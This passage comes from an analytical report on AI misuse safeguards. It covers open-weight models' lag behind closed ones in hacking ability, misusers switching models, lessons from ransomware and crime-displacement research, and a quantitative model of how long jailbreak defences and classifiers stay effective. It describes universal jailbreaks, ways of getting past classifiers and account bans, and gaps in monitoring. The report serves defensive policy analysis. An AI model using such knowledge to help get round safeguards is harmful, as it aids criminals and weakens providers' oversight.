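| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network attack | None (below Claude Sonnet 4.5) | More than 7 months |
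| GLM-5.3 | Index of cybersecurity benchmarks | GPT-5.5 | 4 to 5 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Index of general ability | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | Index of general ability | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days |

Open models are sometimes less far behind in hacking than in other subjects. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from February 2026 in cybersecurity, but one from December 2025 overall. Developers can shorten the lag in a subject by concentrating on it. Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

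The measured lag also depends on whether the developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of roughly 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the longer figure is probably closer to the true gap in ability.

### What a benchmark score is worth to a criminal

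Even a fair match on benchmarks can overstate how useful an open model is in practice. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, and the open-weight models struggled even with well-defined ones such as coding and data analysis. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model. An attacker who gets one try at a victim would need a more reliable model.

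Running the model privately is another obstacle. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary home computer. A criminal would have to buy or rent more powerful hardware, or use a copy hosted by a company that could monitor its customers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the leading models within a year. For a criminal working alone at home, the lag may therefore be closer to a year than to four months.

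Benchmarks may also understate the danger. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, whereas a motivated attacker might. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, tried GLM-5.3 on a real product, the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix some time before users receive the update. From such fixes, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. In 2023 the NCSC had warned that exploits usually circulated within a week after a fix came out, but GLM-5.3's exploits were ready before users could install the fixes.

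In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe argues that no single task holds criminals back, so a private model would benefit them mainly by helping with many tasks at once. A test of exploit writing would not measure most of that benefit.

More importantly, the lag measures how far an open model trails a closed model's full capabilities, which criminals normally can't use. For example, Fable 5's classifiers always block requests to write ransomware, so its higher scores don't help criminals write it unless they can get past the classifiers. On the day it comes out, an open model that is six months behind may be the best one available to them for writing ransomware.

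### Evidence that misusers switch

People who misuse AI have good reasons to switch to open models, but there is little direct evidence of how many have. The most authoritative source, the NCSC's account of the attacks since September 2026, doesn't separate the effect of cheap open models on the attackers' costs from the effect of resold access.

Attacks began to rise within weeks of GLM-5.3's release, which fits a switch to open models. But attackers could also have been using closed models, which were improving over the same period. A wave of critical software flaws was disclosed in late October, and some people called it "Black October". These disclosures are even weaker evidence of a switch, because defenders also use AI to look for flaws, and a disclosure usually means that somebody reported the flaw.

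*There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (Sanabria, 2026) gives a reason to expect less switching than the benchmarks suggest. Attackers were using AI for phishing messages, copies of websites and parts of the attacks themselves, but as of mid-September Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks that used previously unknown flaws, probably because old ones still worked well enough. A criminal who can break in through a three-year-old flaw doesn't need the best model for finding new ones. The same criminal might still want an open model for phishing, but open models have been able to write convincing emails for years.

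Switching is hard to observe because a model that an attacker runs privately leaves no record with any provider. A provider may notice that a suspicious account has become inactive, but it cannot tell whether the owner has given up, opened a new account or downloaded a model. Better evidence would have to come from people who investigate attacks, for instance police who find a model on a seized server or incident responders who recover an attacker's tools.

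### Safeguards or price

Some of the misusers who choose open models would do so even if closed models had no safeguards, because open models are cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one long run of its simulated attack would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28 on tasks that both always solved.

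These savings matter more for some crimes than for others. An extortionist who expects a ransom of $150,000, the recent median among Coveware's clients, has little reason to care whether an attack costs $85 or $46. Someone who attacks 10,000 small targets, hoping a few will pay, would spend $850,000 with Opus but only about $12,000 with V4-Pro. V4-Pro would succeed less often, but at that price it could fail many times and still be the better choice. Criminals who use stolen keys pay nothing for a closed model, so price gives them no reason to switch.

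If misusers leave because of refusals, stricter classifiers will drive more of them to open models, and the number of blocked requests will overstate how much harm the classifiers prevent. If they leave because of price, loosening the safeguards would not bring them back.

The requests that misusers move to another model can indicate whether they switched because of price or safeguards. Someone trying to save money should move most of their work, especially the large, routine jobs, while someone avoiding safeguards should move only the requests that the protected model refuses. The operator of the biology platform described in the previous section moved only the refused requests. This is clear evidence of switching because of safeguards, though it is a single case and the more permissive models that received those requests may not all have been open-weight. The NCSC's emphasis on falling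 costs is more consistent with switching because of price.

Legitimate users also switch because of safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers block penetration testing, so a small security company that can't get approved access has the same reason as a criminal to download GLM-5.3. A rise in downloads after a closed model gets stricter would therefore be weak evidence of criminal use.

### Making open models safer

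Developers of open models have to do their safety work before release. One approach is to delay releasing the weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. It then released them under a license that lets anyone use and change the model, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports. Two weeks is enough time to fix some urgent flaws, but many organizations take longer to install an update.

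In a more ambitious approach, called data filtering, developers remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns the abilities that refusal training would only hide. In October 2026 AISI assessed filtering on open-weight protein models, which biologists use to study and design proteins. It found the method effective and selective, but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning (further training on new data). Filtering may therefore stop someone who only downloads the model but fail against someone who has the missing data and knows how to use it.

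Filtering is probably less promising in cybersecurity than in biology. Material on how to cultivate a dangerous virus is a small, specialized part of what a model learns, and most users would never miss it. But finding a software flaw to exploit it takes much the same skill as finding it to fix it, so a model that had never learned about such flaws would be a worse programmer.

Developers can also publish a description of a biological tool but give the tool itself only to approved users. This limits access only if outsiders can't rebuild the tool from the description. Rebuilding one used to take a skilled team. AISI also tested whether leading coding agents, AI systems that write and run software on their own, can re-create published biological tools from limited information.

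Rebuilding a restricted tool would be a particularly hard form of switching for developers to prevent, because attackers wouldn't have to steal a key, fake a credential or get past the tool's safeguards. The coding agent's provider could in principle notice the attempt, but much of the work would look like ordinary scientific programming, and an open-weight agent would have no provider watching. Developers could make rebuilding harder by withholding the training data as well as the finished tool. That would work best for tools trained on private data, because anyone can get the data, software and computing power needed to rebuild a tool trained on public databases.

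### The case for open release

Open-weight models have benefits that closed ones can't fully match. Despite its warnings, AISI notes that users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their needs and rely on it not to change or disappear. Researchers also need the weights for some kinds of safety work, including AISI's own. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, which has almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who diagnose cassava diseases with a model that runs offline on a phone. These examples support openness in general more than the release of a model that can write exploits.

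Z.ai argued more directly for releasing such a model, saying that advanced cyber defense tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers instead of being controlled by a few closed-model companies. Fasano and colleagues agree that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. Open-source developers maintain much of the software that everyone else depends on, often without pay, and are among those least able to buy the best closed models or apply for special access. The argument is weaker for organizations that are slow to install fixes, because finding more flaws doesn't help them until they install the fixes.

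Supporters of open release also point out that the worst predictions have not come true. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) collects warnings from April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its first model that could build sophisticated exploits on its own. One podcaster said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got hold of it. In early October, Lambert argued that GLM-5.3 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. Lambert concluded that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open in April. By the end of October, after the wave of newly disclosed flaws, Lambert still largely held this view but was nervous about it, and doubted that "fine" was the right word for a costly overhaul of the world's software.

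A month was a short time to judge by, since criminals need time to adopt a new tool and victims may take months to discover a break-in. What happened after August is also an imperfect guide to what would have happened in April, because Anthropic had given Mythos Preview to selected defenders first, almost five months before GLM-5.3's weights came out. According to Fasano and colleagues, those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. If the weights had been public in April, attackers could have started looking for the same flaws on the same day as the defenders.

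## What the ransomware and AI cases share, and where they differ

Defenders' head start of almost five months with Mythos Preview is one of the few effects of an AI safeguard that can be quantified. The record on ransomware is fuller but also has gaps. In the table, "not measured" means there is no usable figure.

| Defense | What it removed | Main response | How long the response took | Effect that remained |
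|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backups | The need to buy a decryption key | Stealing data and threatening to publish it | Five months for Maze's tactic to spread; delay before Maze not measured | 11% of victims who could restore everything paid, against 27% of those with no backups |
| Payment bans and sanctions | Ransoms from certain victims or to certain criminals | New software names (sanctions); not measured (bans) | Two to five months (sanctions); not measured (bans) | Ransoms harder to collect, according to the National Crime Agency (sanctions); not measured (bans) |
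| Takedowns | Servers, leak sites and partners' trust | New websites; affiliates joining other groups | Hours for ALPHV, five days for LockBit | Payments to LockBit fell 79% during 2024; effect on all ransomware not measured |
| Refusals and classifiers | Answers to harmful requests | Universal jailbreaks | 10 minutes to about 30 hours of a tester's work; delay in real use not measured | Not measured outside tests |
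| Usage monitoring and account bans | The misuser's accounts | New accounts, stolen keys, resold access | Days in one case; average not measured | Not measured |
| Keeping capable models closed | Use of the best models without safeguards | Open-weight models | Four to more than seven months for an open model to catch up at hacking | A gap in ability; number of misusers who switched not measured |

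The response times measure different things. Ten minutes is how long a tester worked, five days is how long LockBit took to put up a new website, and four months is how long another company took to release a comparable model. The table therefore can't show that refusals lose their effect faster than takedowns do.

The last column is nearly empty for the AI safeguards. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) comes closest to filling it. The researchers searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels for discussions of AI since ChatGPT's release. They read about 3,200 threads closely and later added a smaller sample that runs to July 2026. Forum members had some early success with jailbreaks, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few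 days or a week. Many turned to open models that run offline, where a known jailbreak keeps working, but these were slower and much less useful. The researchers concluded that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse by novices.

That is encouraging, but the data comes only from open forums and leaves out closed groups and professional extortionists. Someone with a valuable jailbreak has a reason not to post it, and AI companies can read the forums too, so posted methods probably fail sooner than private ones. The data also ends before GLM-5.3 came out and before the rise in AI-driven attacks that the NCSC reported in the autumn.

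### Patterns and their exceptions

Attackers tend to move to the nearest undefended step, and which step is nearest depends on the skills they have now. When victims had good backups, intruders copied files they could already reach. The operator of the biology platform sent other companies' models only the requests that Claude refused. Extortionists had used encryption for years, but Coveware saw no lasting return to it in attacks on its clients after victims stopped paying for silence, perhaps because many groups had lost their skilled developers.

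When an AI model refuses a request, the attacker's easiest alternative may not involve AI. Hughes and colleagues found that novices got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. A refusal barely hinders these novices, so counting blocked requests would exaggerate how much crime refusals prevent. From January 2026, forum members took up Claude in large numbers, but mostly for ordinary programming to support their schemes. A safeguard could hardly block that work without also blocking honest programmers.

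Attackers who change methods to get around a defense usually lose something they don't quickly get back. Evil Corp had to share its ransoms once it hid behind LockBit's software, and the forum members who switched to offline models got worse answers. Double extortion is the main exception. Ransoms were several times larger when attackers had stolen data, so some attackers ended up better off. They could have stolen data earlier, but had little reason to experiment while selling decryption keys paid well. A defense can therefore push attackers toward a more profitable method they had overlooked. The AI cases contain no clear equivalent so far.

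Attackers' new methods can also stop working. The estimated share of Clop's victims who paid fell from about a quarter in 2021 to almost none in 2024, and a posted jailbreak rarely works for more than a week. But a method stops working only if somebody can respond to it, as victims did by learning to refuse to pay and AI companies do by retraining their classifiers. A jailbreak for an open model works for as long as people use that model. The model also loses value to attackers, but more slowly, as software makers fix the flaws it can find.

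There is less evidence that pressure makes attackers behave worse. ALPHV invited its affiliates to attack hospitals after its takedown, and some extortionists turned to harassing executives as fewer victims paid. But LockBit mostly reposted old victims after its takedown. ALPHV still had working software and affiliates willing to use it, while the police had damaged LockBit's reputation as well as its servers. A partly successful takedown may carry a greater risk of retaliation than a more successful one, but two cases are too few to establish that.

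Pressure can also draw new people into crime. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking by bypassing checks or supplying access cards, according to *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST, a British center for research on security threats. The Medusa member who offered a BBC employee a share of a ransom tried something similar. AI companies should expect attackers to make similar offers to staff at organizations they approve to use restricted models.

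### How often crime moves elsewhere

These six cases all involve determined adversaries, so they may exaggerate how often blocked offenders find another way. Criminologists have studied many more cases. *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) started with more than 200 evaluations of situational crime prevention. The data in 102 of them allowed at least one check for side effects, for a total of 574 checks.

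For each check, two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence was consistent with displacement. They also looked for the opposite, a diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls among places or targets the measure did not cover. This can happen when offenders overestimate how far a measure reaches. The reviewers found displacement in 26% of the checks and diffusion in 27%. Thirteen studies had enough data to compare effect sizes. When crime moved to other places in those studies, the increase there was on average smaller than the reduction the measure had achieved.

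*The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, breaks down 572 of the checks, and this breakdown is more useful here than the totals.

| Change the researchers looked for | Checks | Found displacement | Found diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Another type of offense | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Another target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Another method | 49 | 11 | 6 |
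| Another time | 31 | 11 | 5 |

Diffusion is as common as displacement overall only because of the checks on place, which make up almost half the total. Without them, displacement appears in 84 of 300 checks (28%) and diffusion in 52 (17%). Ransomware groups and AI misusers mainly change their methods, tools and targets, so these figures are the better guide. They are less encouraging than the usual summary of this research, although more than 70% of the 300 checks still found no displacement.

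The counts have other weaknesses. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the studies had designs too weak for confident conclusions. Guerette and Bowers also left out evaluations of targeted police tactics, the nearest equivalent of a takedown, and counted a slight shift the same as a complete one. Some displacement goes undetected, for instance when offenders switch to a crime that victims seldom report. The Center gives internet fraud as an example of a crime that is hard to detect.

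Later reviews don't settle how common displacement is. CREST covered studies published up to March 2021 and found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 that looked for it, or 55%. It counted a study if even one of its checks was positive, so this figure doesn't show that displacement has doubled since 2009. Diffusion appeared in 30 of the 33 studies that looked for it, possibly because researchers mostly look for it where they already expect it. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas, found that displacement was uncommon there.

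CREST's summary does not mention online crime, and the other two reviews are mostly about physical places. A textbook chapter, *Situational Crime Prevention*, calls situational measures by far the most common way of preventing cybercrime but says it is still unclear whether they work against it.

Displacement may be more common online than offline. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, career criminals and people who offend for money are the most likely to move, and most ransomware operators fit that description. Even highly motivated offenders lose time learning new methods, but the delay is shorter online. A burglar has to get to know a new neighborhood, while an AI user can try another company's model in minutes, and a criminal who lacks a skill can often buy it as a service.

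### An online takedown with better records

Booters are websites that, for a few dollars a month, let customers knock other people's websites or home connections offline by flooding them with traffic. The evidence on this online crime is unusually good. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used web traffic and four separate records of attacks to study two rounds of police seizures. In December 2022 the FBI seized the web addresses of 48 of the largest booters, and just over half came back, typically within a day. The police seized 13 more addresses in May 2023, and all the affected booters returned, typically within two days.

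The websites returned so quickly that, by that measure, the operation failed almost at once. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40% after the first round, and this effect lasted about six weeks. But the booters that returned had 80 to 90% fewer visitors than before, and they did not regain that traffic in the months that the researchers tracked them. Smaller, newer booters appear to have taken over much of the business. The operation therefore did lasting damage to many of the booters it hit but very little to the supply of attacks. In the case of ransomware, leak sites make these two effects harder to tell apart.

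Even six weeks may overstate the effect, because attacks often dip around Christmas, and Vu and colleagues treat the measured fall as an upper bound on what the police achieved. The second round had no clear effect on attacks, which is weak evidence against relying on the frequent interventions that Meurs and colleagues recommend. The first round may already have driven out the less committed operators.

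An earlier and much cheaper campaign worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, British police spent a few thousand pounds on search advertisements telling people who looked for booters that such attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for those six months while attacks on other countries kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the advertisements did. Many booter customers are teenagers who don't realize they are breaking the law. Casual misusers of AI may also be easy to deter, for instance by reminding them that the provider keeps records, but professional extortionists are not.

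### Where the comparison breaks down

Thousands of organizations have to protect their own backups, and attackers can always look for one that hasn't. An AI company can change a classifier once and protect every user of its service. This is probably why attackers have kept deleting backups for years while a posted jailbreak lasts days. On this point, ransomware makes safeguards look like they decay faster than they should on a well-maintained closed model. But central control also means that a new jailbreak works across the whole service until the company finds it. Each company's fix also protects only its own service, and a misuser needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, as Zhipu's retreat from Fable showed.

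A ransomware group needs regular income and a good reputation among affiliates, but someone who wants to cause mass harm may need to succeed only once. Suppose a safeguard cuts the chance that an attempt works from 10% to 1%. An extortionist who makes 100 attempts can then expect one payout instead of ten and may have to close. Someone who needs only one success still has a 63% chance of getting it in 100 attempts, if the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes. If monitoring stops that person after ten attempts, the chance drops to about 10%. For the worst kinds of misuse, then, generalizing from ransomware would overstate the value of a partly effective safeguard and understate the importance of monitoring.

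But such people are probably much rarer than extortionists. They may also lack the money and partners that let ransomware groups recover from setbacks, so they could take longer to find a way around a safeguard. Safeguards would then weaken more slowly, even though each failure matters more.

Researchers can count the victims that ransomware groups list, though imperfectly, but most AI misuse leaves no public trace. Providers seldom notice when banned users successfully return, so their reports probably make account bans look more durable than they are. Secrecy also slows imitation. Every extortion group could see Maze's website and copy it, but other misusers can't copy a jailbreak that its finder keeps quiet. Secrecy therefore hides some of the decline in safeguards' effectiveness while preventing further decline, and there is no good way to tell which effect is larger.

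The most important difference is that the alternatives to a protected AI model keep improving without any effort by misusers. An affiliate whose ransomware supplier disappears finds other ransomware of roughly the same quality, but legitimate companies spend heavily on improving open-weight models, and misusers get the results free. In April 2026, according to AISI, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its tests began. By late August, anyone could download GLM-5.3, which roughly matched GPT-5.5 on Epoch AI's benchmarks. GPT-5.5's safeguards would by then have been protecting much less, even if nobody had ever got past them.

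Ransomware has a weak parallel in the falling price of stolen network access, but it has no comparable limit on how long a defense can matter. On this point, relying on the ransomware record would overestimate how long AI safeguards last. Better models also help defenders, and an attacker with an open model cannot exploit a flaw that defenders have already fixed. As a safeguard weakens, the harm it could prevent may therefore shrink too.

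### How far to trust ransomware as a guide

One reason to use ransomware as a guide is that some of the people who misuse AI are already extortionists. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters used a stolen Claude key to attack companies, and for them AI is another tool for extortion. Other misusers rely on resellers, who depend on repeat customers much as ransomware groups depend on affiliates, so distrust can hurt both. Hughes and colleagues saw a notable increase in obvious scams in 2026, many of them by sellers offering access to Claude that they did not have.

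Ransomware also has a long enough history to show what happens after attackers first adapt to a defense. By 2025 few victims were paying to keep stolen data from being published, even though in April 2020, five months after Maze's first leak, an observer could reasonably have concluded that data theft had made backups nearly useless against extortion. Attackers have found ways around most AI safeguards, but defenders have only begun to learn from them, so the first jailbreak is a poor basis for predicting how much protection will remain.

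However, ransomware is well known partly because its operators adapt so well. Criminals who gave up when they met a good backup left no leak site for researchers to study. Treating ransomware as typical therefore means assuming an unusually high rate of displacement, when most of the checks that Guerette and Bowers counted found none. The timescales don't carry over either. The effect of a takedown lasts until the group has rebuilt its servers and won back affiliates, whereas an AI safeguard lasts until somebody finds a jailbreak or releases a comparable open model, neither of which depends much on a criminal gang's internal affairs.

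The objection about dates seems decisive, and the objection about selection is a reason to treat ransomware as a pessimistic case for misuse in general. At least for misusers who want money, the list of likely responses still applies, as does the need to check whether a response leaves attackers worse off. It is doubtful that even these apply to someone planning mass harm, because they assume a person who stops when the returns fall.

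Prices may be easier to compare than dates. Hughes and colleagues suggest tracking what sellers charge for images that mainstream AI models refuse to make, since a rising price could mean that safeguards are getting harder to avoid. They take the existence of these sellers as a sign that safeguards work to some extent, because customers would not pay for images they could easily make themselves. But in 2023 one forum seller charged $1 for a fake nude picture of a real person, so the safeguards were hardly an obstacle to anyone willing to pay.

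## Estimating how long a safeguard stays effective

Black-market prices can suggest whether a safeguard is getting harder to bypass, but not how many months of protection it will give. A rough estimate of that needs three numbers: how often someone breaks the safeguard, how long each repair takes, and how soon a comparable AI model without safeguards comes out. The calculation below shows how these numbers combine, using round, illustrative values rather than measurements of a real system.

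### Breaks and repairs

Let the break time *B* be the average time from a safeguard's latest repair to the next working way around it. Let the repair time *R* be the average time from the appearance of a way around it to its closure. Over many such cycles, the safeguard holds for a share of the time equal to

*C* = *B* / (*B* + *R*)

If *B* is 20 days and *R* is 5 days, the safeguard holds for 20 days out of every 25, or 80% of the time. Doubling *B* to 40 days or halving *R* to 2.5 days raises the share to 89%, because the share depends only on the ratio of *B* to *R*. Halving *R* is often easier, since a provider controls its own repairs but not the people looking for jailbreaks.

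Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) contains a forecast of this kind for the company's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic expected highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks to be available on at most one day in every five to ten, which corresponds to a *C* of at least 80 to 90%. It also said it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. At 80%, *B* is four times *R*, so the forecast implies a new public jailbreak 4 to 40 days after each repair. At 90%, the range is 9 to 90 days. Anthropic made this forecast before it had much experience running the safeguards.

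Training a new classifier takes little of the repair time. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to build one and an hour or two to evaluate it, though deploying it could take days. Noticing the jailbreak can take much longer. If a provider needs 15 days to notice a jailbreak and five more to fix it, *R* is 20 days and the safeguard in the example holds only half the time.

Safeguards with the same value of *C* can also carry very different risks. A safeguard with a break time of 200 days and a repair time of 50 also holds 80% of the time. Someone who needs a month of help could finish during one 50-day gap, but could finish during 5-day gaps only by stopping and resuming when the next one opens. An extortionist who needs an afternoon of help could use either gap.

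### From test hours to break time

*B* is the hardest input to estimate. Red-teaming instead measures *T*, the average working time one person needs to find a way around the safeguard. If *N* people search independently, and each has a constant chance of success per hour of work, the first success comes after about *T*/*N* hours. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) uses the same rule to model how adversaries get hold of restricted AI. When several independent routes each have a constant rate of success, the rates add up.

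AISI's red team needed just over seven hours to break the safeguards on one well-protected model. The table shows the estimated lifetime of a safeguard that takes that much work to break, and of one that takes 100 times as much.

| Hours each searcher would need (*T*) | People searching (*N*) | Hours each spends per week | Expected wait for the first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 7 weeks |
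| 7 | 10 | 1 | 5 days |
| 7 | 100 | 10 | About an hour |
| 700 | 10 | 1 | 16 months |

Treating seven hours as the lifetime could therefore be far too pessimistic or too optimistic.

The third row also shows where the rule fails, because nobody can finish seven hours of necessary work in one hour. If the chance of success were constant, a person who had searched for 30 hours would be no closer than one who had just begun. The results of Anthropic's public challenge suggest otherwise. Participants spent about 11 hours each on average, but the four who answered all eight questions each needed at least 33 hours, and 50 on average. If a third of all the hours in the challenge came after a participant's thirty-third, a constant chance of success would put all four successes in that third only about 1% of the time. Even participants who had seven answers needed at least three more hours for the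 eighth. Finding a universal jailbreak therefore seems to depend more on completing a series of steps than on luck, and adding searchers shortens the wait by less than *T*/*N* suggests.

People also don't search independently. If the first finder publishes the method, everyone has it after roughly *T*/*N* hours. If every finder keeps quiet, each misuser has to spend *T* hours. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) measured how working attacks spread in an online game. Players wrote instructions for a language model guarding an imaginary bank account, tried to trick the models guarding other players' accounts, and could read every attack on their own account. Within a week, players reused 10% of the attacks that had beaten them, compared with 0.03% of similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached them. The game rewarded attacking, so the 10% is weak evidence of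 how often criminals would reuse attacks, but the contrast shows that people strongly prefer a method they have seen work.

After players changed their defenses, attacks of the kind that had beaten them succeeded less often, by 24.5 percentage points relative to other defenders, but some still worked. When a repair is only partial and attackers share their methods, the next attacker can start from the last method instead of from nothing, so later breaks may take less time than the first.

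Retraining on many variations of known attacks should reduce this problem. When Anthropic retrained on variations of attacks from the first half of its red-teaming data, the success rate of attacks from the second half fell from 11% to 0.53%, but wrongful blocks on one set of advanced science questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. This was a fairly easy test because both halves came from the same red-teaming program.

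### When an open model catches up

Even a perfect safeguard stops protecting a given capability once an open-weight model has it too. If *L* is the open-weight lag, the safeguard gives protection for about

*P* = *L* × *B* / (*B* + *R*)

With a lag of six months and 80% coverage, *P* is 4.8 months. Six months is within the 4-to-7-month range that AISI found for hacking. During that time, the provider in the example would have to notice and repair about seven breaks.

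| Change to one input | Share of time the safeguard holds | Months of protection |
|---|---|---|
| None (*B* = 20 days, *R* = 5 days, *L* = 6 months) | 80% | 4.8 |
| Break time doubles to 40 days | 89% | 5.3 |
| Repair time halves to 2.5 days | 89% | 5.3 |
| Repair time rises to 20 days | 50% | 3.0 |
| Lag falls to 4 months | 80% | 3.2 |
| Lag doubles to 12 months | 80% | 9.6 |

The lag matters most. Lengthening the lag by 10% adds 10% to the protection, while lengthening the break time by 10% adds only about 2%. If a provider already repairs breaks quickly, making the safeguard harder to break adds little protection, because *P* can never exceed *L*. A slow provider can gain more by speeding up its repairs. With a repair time of 60 days, the safeguard would give only 1.5 months of protection, and cutting the repair time to five days would more than triple that. Providers also have far more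 control over their repairs than over other companies' open models.

Misusers don't always have to wait for an open model. If an open model would take six months to arrive on average and another route, such as a stolen key, would take 12, the average wait for whichever comes first is about four months under Commey's rule. For some tasks, an alternative may exist from the start. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) project automatically combined more than 60 common jailbreaks and tried them on four companies' flagship models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted all of them, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were vulnerable to many universal jailbreaks. If Gemini or Grok is good enough for a particular crime, Fable's safeguards barely delay it. A provider should therefore estimate *L* separately for each kind of misuse, starting from the least guarded model capable of it.

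### Casual and determined misusers

So far the model treats all misusers alike. Suppose instead that 1,000 people want to misuse an AI model. Of these, 950 are casual and give up after an hour, while 50 are determined and will spend 50 hours. A safeguard that takes ten hours to get past would stop all the casual misusers, who make up 95% of the total, even though the 50 determined ones would defeat it.

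A safeguard that stops 95% of misusers may prevent much less than 95% of the harm. If the 5% who get through are determined misusers who each do 20 times as much harm as a casual one, the safeguard prevents about 49% of the total. If they each do 100 times as much, it prevents 16%. This range is wider than anything in the table above, so for the worst kinds of misuse, who gets through can matter more than *B*, *R* or *L*.

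The two groups also require different defenses. When somebody publishes a jailbreak that works in ten minutes, casual misusers get through as well until the provider blocks it. If public jailbreaks are available 20% of the time, the safeguard stops about 760 of the 1,000 instead of 950. Fast repair therefore mainly protects against casual misuse. A provider depends more on monitoring and limiting access to stop people who find their own jailbreaks and keep them private.

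Commey argues that a sophisticated user can remove an open-weight model's built-in refusals, but that including them may still deter opportunists. They are worth having if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they obstruct, and Commey shows that either can be greater.

### Undetected breaks and cheaper searches

The repair time starts when a way around the safeguard appears, but a provider can record only the breaks it discovers. Some breaks involve no jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's biological-weapons classifiers did not run on its human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 contractors had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. The gap was less serious than an outage of the same length on Claude itself, which is open to the general public. But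 an average repair time calculated only from reported jailbreaks would not include those eleven months.

Break times should also fall as AI reduces the work needed to find jailbreaks. AISI's automated method for finding universal jailbreaks has begun to do this. If *B* drops from 20 days to 10 halfway through the six months, the safeguard holds 67% of the time instead of 80% for the remaining three months, and total protection falls from 4.8 months to 4.4. The loss is small as long as repairs still take five days. If AI speeds up repairs by the same factor as attacks, the safeguard still holds 80% of the time.

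Each day without a working safeguard may also allow more damage than it once did. In 2025 Anthropic counted on jailbreaks to make a model's answers at least somewhat worse. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models and found that jailbreaks reduce performance less as models improve. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest thinking effort, lost very little under nearly all of them. The losses were larger on tasks that need a lot of reasoning and in a preliminary test of the models as agents. The researchers used harmless biology questions, and most of the jailbreaks would not get past current classifiers, so the result doesn't show how easy it is to find a jailbreak that works.

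### A safety case for safeguards

The model above estimates how long a safeguard stays effective, but a company deciding whether to release an AI model needs an estimate of harm. It can organize that estimate as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds. A developer can argue that an AI model lacks the ability to cause serious harm or, if it has that ability, that safeguards keep the risk tolerable.

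*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example of the argument from safeguards. The hypothetical attacker is a lone novice with less than $30,000 who spends weeks or months trying to cause large-scale harm with an AI assistant's help.

The developer first asks a red team to get answers to a representative set of harmful requests, and plots how many answers each tester obtains against the time spent. Testers keep their accounts because constant bans would interrupt the search. A separate team estimates how long a misuser would need to get a new account, and the developer adds that time to a tester's total whenever the system would have banned the tester.

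Experts then estimate the number of attempts each year (*a*), the damage from a successful one (*D*), the chance *p*(*t*) that an attempt lasting time *t* succeeds, and how long people persist, described by a distribution *f*(*t*). The expected yearly damage is

*aD* ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

The integral is the average chance of success across people with different amounts of patience. Safeguards lower it by making the same progress take longer. Suppose a project takes 60 days with an unprotected assistant, and getting around the safeguards adds 40. If 30% of people would persist for 60 days but only 10% for 100, the safeguards cut the number who get that far by two thirds. Like the split between casual and determined misusers, the distribution *f*(*t*) describes how patience varies, but it includes every level in between. Finally, the developer subtracts the damage it would expect if it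 had never released the assistant.

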